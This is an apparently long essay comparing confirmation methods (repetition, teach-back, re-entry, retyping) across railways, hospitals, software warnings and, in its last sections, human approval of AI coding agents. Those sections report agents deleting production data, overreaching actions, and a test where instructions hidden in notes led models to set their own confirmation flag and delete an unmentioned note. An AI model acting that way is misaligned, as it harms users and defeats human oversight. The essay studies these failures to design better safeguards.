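In 2015, the Japan Council for Quality Health Care, which collects reports of medical accidents, issued an alert about four cases in which staff had misinterpreted a spoken order or request. One request used the Japanese verb *utsu*, which can mean to inject or to type, so a request to *utsu* 10 percent sodium chloride could mean giving it to the patient or entering it on the computer. Another used *nuku*, to take out, which could refer to the patient's stomach tube or to the air in his stomach. In both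 cases the listener could have repeated the request word for word and still done the wrong thing. Restating the first request as "I'll inject it now" would have given the speaker a chance to object.

People can also repeat each other's words correctly but disagree about what has been settled. In a scenario from *Clear and concise comms*, by Britain's rail safety body RSSB, a train driver asks a signaller to block two lines so that he can inspect his train. The signaller repeats the request, then says he needs to make sure the area is clear of trains and will call back. The driver thanks him but leaves the cab without waiting for the call, and an express train nearly hits him.

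The signaller's repetition was accurate, but it confirmed only what the driver had asked for. The driver assumed that the lines were already blocked. If the signaller had asked him what he would do next, the answer "check my train" would have revealed the mistake while he was still in the cab.

### Experiments with railway staff

Japanese railways teach a practice called *kakunin kaiwa*, "confirmation conversation", alongside repetition. Hospitals have taken an interest in it too. A newsletter from Kyoto University Hospital (2024) describes it as a conversation in which both people keep checking the content with each other. A driver told to wait for "the next train" might ask, "The 9:14 express?" The practice is looser than teach-back because the listener can ask a question instead of explaining the whole message, and nobody has to prompt him.

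In a 2019 conference poster, *Prevent Communication Error By Talk-Back and Confirmation-Talk*, Nakamura, Kitamura and colleagues noted that both practices were well known but that nobody had confirmed their effect. In their experiment, talk-back (their term for repetition) and confirmation-talk each cut the rate of communication errors by about half.

That seems to make the two practices equally good, but the abstract doesn't give the number of participants or define an error, and the definition matters a great deal. In a US study of three freight railroad dispatch centres, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) found at least one error in 79 percent of exchanges. A rate that high probably includes many departures from standard wording, as the strictest counts of pilots' read-backs did. Halving errors of that kind would matter much less than halving misunderstood instructions.

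The two practices could also have removed different errors. If repetition caught misheard numbers and confirmation talk caught ambiguous words, using both would leave fewer than half of the errors.

In an earlier simulation, Takayasu, Shimazaki and Ishida (2017), in *Communication errors of railroad company employees caused by the mutual operation service*, studied companies whose trains run onto each other's lines. Their staff have to talk to each other, but each company has some terms of its own for the same things. Employees gave more correct answers when they used confirmation conversation than when they used repetition.

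This test put repetition at a disadvantage, because people can repeat an unfamiliar term without understanding it. Conversation might have a smaller advantage, or none, among colleagues who share a vocabulary, which would fit the roughly equal results in the 2019 experiment.

Senders can also remove some ambiguity before anyone has to check for it. In *Learning Method of Communication Error Prevention* (2018), Nakamura's team used accident reports and staff experience to model how communication errors arise on railways. They concluded that learning which expressions are ambiguous helps prevent errors, as do repetition and confirmation talk, and they developed training in all three. A doctor who says "inject" instead of *utsu* lowers e, which leaves fewer errors for the listener's reply to reveal.

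### Evidence that patients understand more

The best single test of explaining back took place in US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, where doctors already used a computer program called iMedConsent to obtain patients' consent to surgery. *Enhancement of surgical informed consent by addition of repeat back* (Fink and colleagues, 2010) describes the test, which added a module that had patients recount what they had been told. The VA called this "repeat back", but *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent* (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues) defines it as repeating the key points in one's own words, which makes it a form of teach-back.

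The trial enrolled 575 patients at seven medical centres and randomly assigned them to consent with or without the module. Its registration by the VA Office of Research and Development lists four operations: gallbladder removal, hip replacement, prostate surgery and carotid endarterectomy, which clears a narrowed artery in the neck. After the consent discussion, patients answered a questionnaire about their own procedure.

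| | With repeat back | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average comprehension score, all patients | 71.4% | 68.2% |
| Average comprehension score, carotid endarterectomy | 73.4% | 67.7% |
| Time to obtain consent | 2.6 minutes longer | |

The overall gain was 3.2 percentage points, which would be about two-thirds of one extra correct answer on a test of 20 equally weighted questions. Patients who explained the information back still got 28.6 percent wrong, so the module removed only about a tenth of the wrong answers. The reported P value of 0.03 implies that the true gain could plausibly range from almost nothing to about 6 points.

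The larger gain among carotid patients may be real, but it was the largest of four, and the largest of several results tends to be partly due to chance. Patients also took the test soon after the discussion. Recounting the main points had just given some of them practice for it, so some of the gain may have faded before the operation.

Temple Health's toolkit for hospitals ranks checking what patients have understood above anything else that staff can do to make consent better informed. That may be true, but the VA result suggests that checking adds little to an already structured process. The benefit could be larger where doctors otherwise explain little, or where they keep explaining and checking until the patient gets everything right, though the trial could not show either.

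A study of surgery for spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, suggests that gains can last. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent*, a survey of the field, reports that researchers tested patients on what they had learned and gave them feedback. These patients did better on a knowledge test at admission, at discharge and six months after the operation. However, testing with feedback is not quite teach-back, because a patient can answer a test question without putting the explanation into words.

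### Evidence that patients do better

Better comprehension doesn't guarantee better health, because a patient can understand an instruction and not follow it. The two groups in the VA trial rated the quality of their decision making similarly. A 3-point difference in comprehension would rarely change whether someone has a gallbladder removed.

*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, a systematic review of randomised trials, summarises a recent meta-analysis of teach-back with adult patients and their care partners. The meta-analysis found no consistent effect on knowledge, yet it found improvements in self-efficacy (people's confidence that they can manage their condition) and in how well people followed health advice. The certainty of this evidence was low to very low.

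If teach-back worked only by correcting misunderstandings, patients' knowledge should improve before their behaviour does. Perhaps saying "I ring you straight away" works as a small commitment, or patients respond to a nurse who spends longer with them. But the studies differed greatly and the evidence is weak, so the pattern may not be real.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "teach-back" to mean different things. Some of the paediatric trials tested teach-back alone, while others combined it with pictograms, demonstrations, telehealth support or school lessons. The reviewers decided that an average across these trials would be hard to interpret, since a benefit could come from any part of a combination. The earlier review, *Teach-back*, excluded most such combinations for the same reason.

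The review of surgical consent describes a 2013 heart-failure study with the same problem. White and colleagues followed 276 patients over 13 months, using teach-back together with collaborative care planning. Patients whose teaching lasted longer retained significantly more. The additional rounds of explaining and correcting may have helped, or the additional teaching alone may have. To separate the two, researchers would have to give a comparison group the same extra teaching time without asking them to explain anything.

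None of these medical studies compared explaining with repeating word for word. They provide rather weak evidence that asking for an explanation is better than not asking.

### When to repeat and when to explain

Exact repetition suits numbers, names and short standard messages. In Kyoto University Hospital's example, a staff member asks for 5 litres of oxygen for a named patient, the receiver repeats the name and the amount, and the sender confirms both. A reworded reply such as "I'll turn his oxygen up" shows that the receiver understands the task, but it omits the amount and could leave doubt about which patient is meant. For the same reason, RailSafe pairs repetition with the phonetic alphabet, which makes individual letters harder to mishear.

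Asking the receiver to explain a message suits purposes, conditions and consequences, particularly when the receiver will act later and alone. The man with the painkiller has to recognise a symptom and decide what to do without the doctor there. By contrast, a pilot turning to a heading needs the right number, and the controller can watch him turn.

The choice between repetition and explanation depends on which errors people make, as an invented example shows. Suppose the listener notices every error that either method reveals. Repetition reveals 90 percent of wrong numbers but no misunderstood conditions. Explanation reveals 80 percent of misunderstood conditions but only 60 percent of wrong numbers, because people leave some numbers out.

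| Errors per 1,000 messages | Left after repeating everything | Left after explaining everything | Left after repeating numbers and explaining conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic: 10 wrong numbers, 30 misunderstood conditions | 31 | 10 | 7 |
| Control room: 30 wrong numbers, 5 misunderstood conditions | 8 | 13 | 4 |

Dividing the message between repetition and teach-back works best in both the clinic and the control room. In the control room, though, it prevents only four more errors per 1,000 than plain repetition and would take more time for every message. In the clinic, the doctor could have the patient repeat "one tablet, twice a day" word for word, then ask what he would do if he saw the warning sign.

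### Time, embarrassment and false records

The extra 2.6 minutes in the VA trial would take a surgeon who obtains consent from ten patients 26 minutes. Fink and colleagues considered the time acceptable to the staff involved, whose opinion of the module was neutral to slightly favourable. Before the trial's results came out, American Medical News (2007) reported that VA doctors and hospitals had mixed responses to the program's prompts. Doctors who already spent time teaching patients could see the prompts as a help, while those who didn't, and whose patients may therefore need teach-back most, could see them as a burden.

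A request to explain something can also feel like an exam. A patient who struggles with medical language may be ashamed to show it, and may repeat the doctor's own words to be safe. The doctor can make this less likely by saying that she wants to check how clearly she explained things. Repeating a dose back is less likely to embarrass a patient, because almost everyone can do it.

The listener has a harder job too. She can easily compare "five litres" with "five litres", but she has to interpret a paraphrase. If the patient says he will take the tablets "morning and night", the doctor has to decide whether he has forgotten about food or just didn't mention it. If she lets it pass because he sounds sensible, h falls, which may cancel some of the benefit of making the error visible. Controllers let plenty of faulty read-backs pass as "close enough" even though they were comparing fixed phrases.

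Staff may also believe they are using teach-back when they aren't. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method* cites a 2019 study of medical residents, doctors in specialist training, who thought they used it to confirm understanding 60 percent of the time but actually did so 2.5 percent of the time. After training, the figure rose to 53 percent.

Some of the residents may have counted "Do you understand?" as teach-back. A doctor who does that can honestly record that she checked the patient's understanding. A hospital that measured teach-back by asking these residents would have overestimated its use 24-fold. Training clearly helped, at least while the researchers were measuring.

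Writing down what the patient said would be harder to do by mistake than ticking a box. A note such as "Will ring if stools black" requires the doctor to have an answer to write down, although a hurried doctor could supply one from memory of what patients usually say. An observer or a recording would provide better evidence, but the cost would probably limit their use to occasional samples.

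## Experiments that compared clicking with re-entering the details

Doctors seldom enter an order in the wrong patient's record, but *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* estimates that even an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would put about 600,000 orders a year in the wrong record in the United States. Some hospitals therefore make doctors confirm the patient's identity first, either by clicking or by re-entering a few details. Because the software can randomly assign doctors to different methods and records every order, researchers have compared the methods in ordinary work.

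### A randomised trial on wrong-patient orders

*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and Schechter, 2013) reports a trial that ran in a large hospital system from December 2010 to June 2011. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw the patient's name, sex and age on opening the order screen and clicked once to confirm them. Another group had to enter the patient's initials, sex and age before they could reach the order screen. A control group did neither.

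The researchers counted errors by searching the records for a pattern that a doctor leaves when she notices her own mistake. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) defines the pattern as an order that a doctor retracts within 10 minutes and then places for another patient within the next 10 minutes. For example, she orders a chest X-ray for one man at 10:02, cancels it at 10:05 and orders it for his neighbour at 10:08. The researchers used this method to estimate that staff at four hospitals had placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009, or about 14 a day.

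Clicking and re-entering the details both substantially reduced wrong-patient orders, according to ECRI. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), which describes a similar project at SBH Health System in the Bronx, gives the reduction from re-entry as 41 percent. Because clicking also helped, the advantage of re-entry over clicking is smaller than that. The click came with the patient's details, which gave the doctor a reason to look that a bare click would not.

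### Later studies, and whether the effect lasts

SBH's emergency department asked staff to enter the patient's initials and year of birth. Over eight weeks, wrong-patient orders fell by 35 percent. The project compared the periods before and after the change without a randomised control group, so other changes in those weeks could have contributed.

In *Intercepting wrong-patient orders in a computerized provider order entry system* (2014), Green, Hripcsak and colleagues tested a method without re-entry in five New York emergency departments. A box showing the patient's identity appeared at the start of each ordering session, and the doctor could confirm it only after 2.5 seconds. NEJM Journal Watch reports that wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000.

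| Study | What the doctor had to do | Fall in wrong-patient orders | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelman and colleagues | Enter initials, sex and age | 41% | 6.6 seconds per session |
| SBH | Enter initials and year of birth | 35% | 6.2 seconds per session at first |
| Green and colleagues | Wait 2.5 seconds, then confirm | 30% | 2.1 minutes per shift |

The studies took place in different hospitals, so the differences between their results are too small to rank the methods. But a forced pause followed by a click had most of the benefit of re-entry, so some of that benefit may come from the time re-entry takes. To find out how much, a trial would need a group that waits six seconds and then clicks.

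Only Green's team measured the effect years later. According to The Hospitalist, wrong-patient orders were still 25 percent below the original rate two years after the change. This is encouraging because doctors had by then seen the box on every shift, but the team tested a delay, not re-entry. The re-entry studies lasted months at most. At SBH, staff who knew the system well took 4.0 seconds instead of 6.2. They may have become quicker at typing or stopped looking so carefully.

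Green's team calculated that the box took 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each error it averted. At 2.1 minutes a shift, that is one averted error every 43 shifts, so an individual doctor would rarely see the box prevent an error. Only 21 percent of the retracted orders were for drugs, while 41 percent were for diagnostic procedures. If the box worked equally well for every kind of order, averting one wrong drug order would take about seven hours.

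### Errors that the count leaves out

The method counts only errors that doctors notice and correct quickly. It misses cases where a drug goes to the wrong patient and nobody notices, or a nurse finds out an hour later. These errors matter most, and a confirmation could prevent a larger or smaller share of them than of the errors doctors catch themselves.

A fall in the count could also mean that doctors notice fewer of their errors. Suppose doctors place 100 wrong-patient orders and quickly retract 60. If re-entering the details makes them more confident, so that they still place 100 but retract only 40, the count falls by a third although patients are no safer. The Japanese students who searched faster when they could see their own earlier marks may have become similarly overconfident. Overconfidence probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because doctors in Green's study backed out of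 about 1 ordering session in 200 after finding they had chosen the wrong patient.

That rate is far higher than the measured improvement of 0.6 errors per 1,000 orders. Many of these doctors would presumably have noticed the wrong name anyway before placing an order. Others might have placed an order and never retracted it, in which case the actual improvement is larger than the measured one.

Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, found 15 papers on ways to search records for these errors, so the measure is not limited to one hospital. Adelman's group is still working on the measure and published *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* in September 2026.

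### Where the re-entered details come from

A doctor might mean to treat Maria Lopez, who is 64, but open the record of Manuel Lora, who is 38. Whether entering the patient's details exposes the mistake depends on where the doctor gets them.

| Source of the details | What she enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her memory of the patient she means to treat | ML, female, 64 | The software refuses, and she finds the mistake |
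| The screen, where she notices the wrong name | Nothing | She closes the record |
| The screen, without noticing the name | ML, male, 38 | The software accepts, and the order goes to Lora |

The comparison effect catches the slip in the top row, and the attention effect catches it in the middle row. Neither effect works if someone copies the details from the screen without noticing the name, because the software then compares the record with itself.

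This reverses the advice from the Cali example, where the pilot had to read from the display and not from memory. A restatement has to supply information that the person or system checking it doesn't already have. The ordering software already has a record of which chart is open, so the doctor's restatement has to show which patient the doctor has in mind.

Staff at SBH said the box made them realise they had the wrong patient before they entered anything, which suggests that it worked by making them pay attention. The comments are anecdotal, and the trials didn't report how often the software refused an entry. A hospital could measure this by logging refused entries separately from sessions that doctors abandoned.

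Neighbouring names in an alphabetical list usually share a surname initial, so a doctor who clicks one line too low may find that the initials still match. The doctor can then notice the error only from the patient's age and sex. Asking for more details would distinguish more patients, but it would take more time and give doctors more reason to copy them.

Even re-entering a patient's details perfectly from memory can't correct a wrong belief about who needs the order. If a doctor thinks the woman in bed 4 is Maria Lopez when she is someone else, the doctor will enter Lopez's details and the software will accept them. It will also accept an order for the wrong drug if the patient's details are right. SBH described its target as "wrong patient, right order", and all three studies concern this kind of slip. They provide no evidence that confirming an identity makes doctors reconsider a treatment.

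Showing a photograph of the patient may prevent some of the same slips, and it takes no extra time or action from the doctor. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that the odds of a wrong-patient order were 40 percent lower when a child's record included a photograph. The photograph study mentioned at the start of this section also found a significant reduction, across about 2.6 million orders. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so the patients with photographs may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. Still, a doctor who has just examined a child may recognise a wrong face sooner than a wrong birth year.

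### Retyping the name of a suspicious publisher

Experiments with software warnings test something else, because the person may not yet know there is anything to worry about. In Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues' *Your Attention Please* (2013), people recruited online to review games reached a website that seemed to need Microsoft's Silverlight plug-in. They had to choose whether to install it in a box that resembled a Windows warning. The box listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra i and two zeros in place of o's, for others.

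The researchers tried twelve versions of the box on 2,277 people, each of whom saw it once. In the typing version, anyone who moved the mouse towards "install" had to retype the publisher's name first, and could not paste it. In the tracing version, they had to move the mouse across the name. Another version highlighted the name and locked the button for five seconds. People could always cancel without doing any of this.

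Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone to pick the publisher from a list, to distinguish people who installed the software without knowing the publisher's name from people who knew it and installed it anyway. The table covers people who saw the misspelled name in every column except the last.

| Version of the box | Installed, couldn't identify the publisher | Installed, identified the publisher | Did not install | Installed when the publisher was genuine |
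|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buttons | 44 of 87 (51%) | 9 (10%) | 34 (39%) | 63% |
| Trace the name | 22 of 86 (26%) | 9 (10%) | 55 (64%) | 56% |
| Highlight and wait | 14 of 96 (15%) | 16 (17%) | 66 (69%) | 60% |
| Type the name | 8 of 96 (8%) | 23 (24%) | 65 (68%) | 60% |

With ordinary buttons, people installed the suspicious software almost as often as the genuine one. Requiring people to type roughly halved the suspicious installations but hardly affected the genuine ones, so people weren't cancelling only out of annoyance.

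Typing the publisher's name was much better at making people aware of the name than at helping them judge whether the software was safe. Only 8 percent installed the software without being able to name the publisher, compared with 51 percent of those with ordinary buttons. But 24 percent installed it even though they could identify the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft", more than twice the share with ordinary buttons. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software, a mistaken judgment that retyping the name would not correct.

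The two groups are less distinct than the table suggests. Typing a name letter by letter probably helps people remember it, so some may have picked the right name from the list without having thought it odd when they installed the software. Even so, typing had drawn their attention to the name, and they had not acted on it.

Copying from the screen did not defeat this check, because "Miicr0s0ft" is visibly misspelled. It would defeat a check of a patient's identity, because "ML, male, 38" looks normal and only the doctor's memory of the patient she wants can show that it is wrong. The typed field can also expose expectation bias. Someone who sees what he expects and types "Microsoft" will find the button still locked, because his entry doesn't match the name on the screen. A pilot's confident call of "fifteen, fifteen, green light" could not expose that bias.

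In a smaller experiment, 573 people were asked to grant a game access to either a website cookie or all the files on their computer. Of those with ordinary buttons, 51 percent granted access to all their files, compared with 2 of the 28 (7 percent) who had to type the permission. But typing also seems to have discouraged people from granting the harmless request. Only 7 of the 30 (23 percent) who had to type allowed the cookie, compared with 57 percent of those with buttons. Some of the apparent caution may therefore have been reluctance to type.

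### Noticing a change after many harmless boxes

People in these experiments saw the box only once, but most confirmations are familiar, so in their third experiment the researchers tried to create a habit within five minutes. They asked people to answer as many boxes as they could by pressing "Yes". Each box had a status line, which at first only counted the boxes answered so far. After 150 seconds it changed to an instruction to finish early by pressing "No". The researchers measured how many people pressed "No" the first time this instruction appeared.

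Only 14 percent of people with ordinary buttons responded to the change, compared with 58 percent of those who traced the line and 73 percent of those who typed it. However, typing is slow, so the typing group had answered a median of only 6 boxes before the change, compared with 54 for the group with ordinary buttons. The number of repetitions can't explain the whole gap, because the tracing group had answered a median of 17 boxes, while a second group with ordinary buttons had answered only 22 and just 13 percent of its members responded. But 6 boxes are too few to show that typing stops people from answering out of habit.

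The advantage of typing over a wait was also uncertain. Highlighting the line and locking the button for five seconds got 59 percent of people to respond, which was not statistically significantly different from typing. By the end of the practice period, people took about 16 seconds to type each line, 7 to respond after the highlight and wait, and 1 to click an ordinary button.

A follow-up, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues' *Harder to Ignore?*, dealt with the unequal repetitions by showing people a set number of boxes before the change. With ordinary buttons, the share of people who noticed the change fell as the number of boxes rose. It did not fall in the two versions that made people interact with the line itself, which were typing and tracing, according to Busse, Fahl and colleagues' *Replication* (2019). In the typing group, the share even rose with repetition, although many people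 found typing annoying and it did not get faster.

When Busse's team repeated the experiment with ordinary buttons and tracing, tracing no longer looked immune to habit. These are the shares who pressed "No" the first time they should have:

| Harmless boxes first | Ordinary buttons, original | Ordinary buttons, repeat | Tracing, original | Tracing, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
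| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Each percentage comes from about 90 to 110 people. A fall from 55 to 37 percent in groups of that size would happen by chance fewer than 2 times in 100, so the decline in the repeat is probably real. Tracing was still more than twice as effective as ordinary buttons after 20 boxes, but people seem to have learned to make the movement without reading the words under it.

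Typing should resist habit better because a person can't reproduce a sentence without taking in its letters. But Busse's team did not repeat the typing condition, so the claim that it does rests on the original study, in which participants practised for only a few minutes. A doctor who enters patients' initials for two years has far more time to form a habit than someone who has typed 20 status lines.

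The third experiment also made the choice easy once people had read the line, because the line told them what to press. It measured attention, but didn't test whether people would select the wrong object by mistake or misjudge a risk. The researchers also knew in advance which line would matter. In the Silverlight experiment, they chose an installation box partly because only one field, the publisher, could reveal the danger. If the warning sign is in a field that nobody has to type, typing may draw attention away from it, as with the notched triangle that Haga's students looked at but didn't notice.

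### Stakes and look-alike boxes

In these experiments, people had little to lose by ignoring the boxes. In a further experiment, Busse and colleagues let some participants earn 2.5 or 10 cents for each safe message they opened, up to 50 cents. Opening a message signed by "Unknown" lost them everything they had earned so far. Seeing twenty harmless boxes beforehand raised the share of wrong choices by 16 percentage points, while the prospect of losing money lowered it by 12 to 14 points. Tracing made little difference after one box but prevented most of the increase in wrong choices after twenty.

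Participants who had lost more money the first time also made slightly better choices afterwards. A doctor has far more at stake than 50 cents, but she may never find out that she clicked the wrong option.

Inattention to one kind of box can also carry over to another. *The Fog of Warnings* describes an online experiment in which people who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen before. The effect was stronger when the two looked alike. People may therefore pay less attention to a confirmation that appears only for rare, dangerous actions, even the first time they see it, if it looks like the boxes they dismiss all day.

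## Making a person restate an AI agent's action before approving it

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, say that rewriting a login module with an AI coding agent can bring up dozens of approval prompts, one for each file the agent would change and each command it would run. They found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent works, and say that users become "OK-button machines".

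Other programs don't ask for approval unless someone sets them up to. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source programs that run agents or help developers build them. For ordinary calls to outside tools, 32 had no approval step. Half were toolkits, which leave the choice to whoever builds the application, but the other half were finished applications.

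### How people answer approval prompts

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that destroyed, overwrote or leaked files, or could have done so. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. At least six involved both problems.

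A harder prompt can't help someone who has turned prompts off. It may also lead more people to turn them off, since users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session, according to Zhong and colleagues. The reports don't show how often prompts fail, because few people report a prompt that worked.

Uninformative prompts are a problem for restatement too, because a person has to understand an action to restate it. In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, changed it and searched the result. One of the answers the user could choose would also have allowed every later use of the same editing command. A short command can be just as hard to understand, since "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code setup.py contains.

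Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. In the survey, 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent that they skim them, and 21 percent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. These answers are self-reported, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

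About three-quarters of the respondents also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its permission prompts, according to a figure that Salerno and colleagues cite as a sign of approval fatigue. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, though, because most of the actions an agent proposes may be fine. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94.1 percent of the required actions and 40.3 percent of the overreaching ones.

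If only one action in a hundred were an overreach, people who behaved like Yan's participants would approve about 94 percent of all prompts and stop most of the overreaches. Someone who refused 6 percent of prompts at random would have the same approval rate but stop hardly any overreaches. To tell them apart, we would need to know which actions they should have refused.

### One deletion under six designs

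In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, one that a live service depends on. An invented case makes it easier to compare confirmation designs. In this case, a developer asks an agent to clean up after a week of testing. The agent proposes to delete a database that she thinks is a test copy, but an online shop is using it.

She could be wrong in two ways. In the misread-name case, she knows the test copy is called "orders-test". The prompt shows "orders-prod", but she reads it as the name she expects. In the mistaken-belief case, the databases are called "orders-a" and "orders-b". She remembers that orders-b is the test copy, but a colleague moved the shop onto it last week.

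A misread name resembles a slip, while a mistaken belief leads to a mistaken judgment.

| Design | Does a misread name show? | Does a mistaken belief show? | Who or what compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | No | No | Nobody |
| Retype the displayed name | Only if she types the name she expected | No | Software, with the displayed name |
| Name the target and effect with the display hidden | Yes | No | Software, with the command |
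| Choose the real action from a list | Usually | Only if the options say what the database is used for | Software, with the command |
| Write the expected consequence | Yes, if she names the target or its use | Only if the program checks how the database is being used | A program, with the command and its likely effect |
| Tell a second person | If he sees the command | If he knows about the move | The second person |

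With a click, everything depends on whether she reads the prompt, which becomes less likely with habit.

Some software already makes people retype a name before a deletion. As with the misspelled publisher's name, retyping helps if she notices "prod" or types "orders-test" because she expects that name, but not if she copies the name without thinking. Pasting is the easiest way to do that, and if the software blocks pasting, autocomplete may still supply the whole name after two letters. In the mistaken-belief case, she types "orders-b" and sees nothing wrong, because she wants to delete that database.

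If the software hides the agent's command, the person approving it has to answer from her own intention. The screen shows only that the agent has requested a permanent change to a database, and she types which database and what change. If she types "delete orders-test" but the command targets "orders-prod", the software doesn't run it. Having a doctor enter the details of the patient she has in mind, instead of copying them from the open record, works the same way.

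A doctor has already chosen a patient, but an agent often chooses its own target. The developer asked only for a clear-up and may have no particular database in mind. If she can't name the database about to be deleted, that is a good reason to pause, but having to name the target would be tiresome before a routine step she never needed to know about. The check is also weaker if the agent's previous message names the database, because she can copy it from there. If she asks the agent what to write, a match shows only that the agent's answer is consistent with its command.

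Choosing the action from a list takes less typing than restating it. The person approving has to pick which of four things the agent is about to do: delete orders-test, delete orders-prod, remove old rows from orders-test, or copy orders-prod. If the agent is about to delete orders-prod but she assumes it is orders-test and doesn't check, she picks the wrong option, which reveals the mistake. If she picks at random, she passes one time in four. Someone also has to write plausible wrong options for every prompt. If an AI model writes them, people may learn to recognise the correct option by its length or style.

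The list could reveal a mistaken belief if one option were "delete the database behind the shop". But that option would give the person the missing fact, which the prompt could state more simply above an ordinary button.

Asking her what she expects to happen makes her state a belief that the other single-person designs leave unstated. She might write, "This removes an unused copy, and nobody will notice." A program could detect her mistake if it checked recent connections to orders-b and found 340 in the past hour, but not from the command alone, which doesn't show who uses the database. The program would also need some way to interpret her sentence, probably a language model, which may accept a vague answer or reject a good one.

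With this design, people end up using stock phrases such as "the database will be deleted", which repeat the action without stating a consequence. The program could reject those phrases, but the person might then ask a model for something longer. Copying may also go with poorer understanding. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), agent users who copied the task's wording into their prompts understood the resulting code least, and those who added programming syntax understood it most. The prompts may not have caused the difference, since people who already follow the code find it easier to write about it in technical terms.

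A second person can know things that neither the developer nor the software does. If she tells a colleague, "I'm deleting orders-b, the test copy," he may remember the move. He should also read the command himself, because in the misread-name case she would tell him "orders-test" and he would have no reason to object. He may still miss the error or keep quiet, as the surgical teams did with nearly half of the planted errors. After a month of correct requests, he may say "fine" before she finishes. This design also takes two people's time.

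All of these designs need the person to give the answer. Some tools take confirmation through a flag in the command, which the model can set. Yao and colleagues tested this by hiding, in a list of notes, an instruction to delete a note the user hadn't mentioned. Even when the hidden text didn't name the flag, models set it and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts. A restatement box that the agent can fill in would be no safer, so the software has to collect the answer through a channel the agent can't reach.

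### The closest experiments

No published trial seems to have made people restate an AI agent's action before approving it. The closest, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), changed what the approval prompt shows. It gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them on actions that broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the prompt looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

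Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

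Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the relevant facts. The gain from organising those facts is uncertain, because each prompt had only 20 users and the adjusted difference could plausibly range from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People also became slightly more reluctant to approve legitimate actions.

These results mean that restatement has to improve on a good prompt approved with a click, which is harder than improving on a bad one. In the invoice case, a person who restates "send report.csv to the auditor" describes the action correctly but still misses the violation, whereas a prompt stating that the file contains raw rows gives her the information she needs to notice it.

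Cognitive forcing functions are requirements that interrupt automatic acceptance, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which is close to naming a target with the display hidden. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such requirements have reduced overreliance on AI more reliably than explanations have when people make single decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They worked least well for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the same people who click through prompts.

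### What 18 seconds costs

Suppose, for illustration, that restating an action takes 18 seconds longer than clicking to approve it. Someone who answers 200 prompts a day would spend an extra hour restating all of them, but only three extra minutes restating 10.

A reasonable guess is that restating an action adds 18 seconds to each prompt. Moving from the shortest to the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues added 17 seconds, and typing a status line in the habituation experiment took 15 seconds longer than clicking. Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each decision when they only had to allow or deny it, so restating would roughly triple the time per prompt.

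If a person restates only 10 of 200 actions a day, and those 10 include three-quarters of the harmful ones, they get at most three-quarters of the benefit for one-twentieth of the extra time. The benefit per prompt may also last longer, because restating fewer actions gives them less chance to form a habit. However, restating those 10 doesn't help them catch a harmful action among the other 190.

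### Choosing the ten

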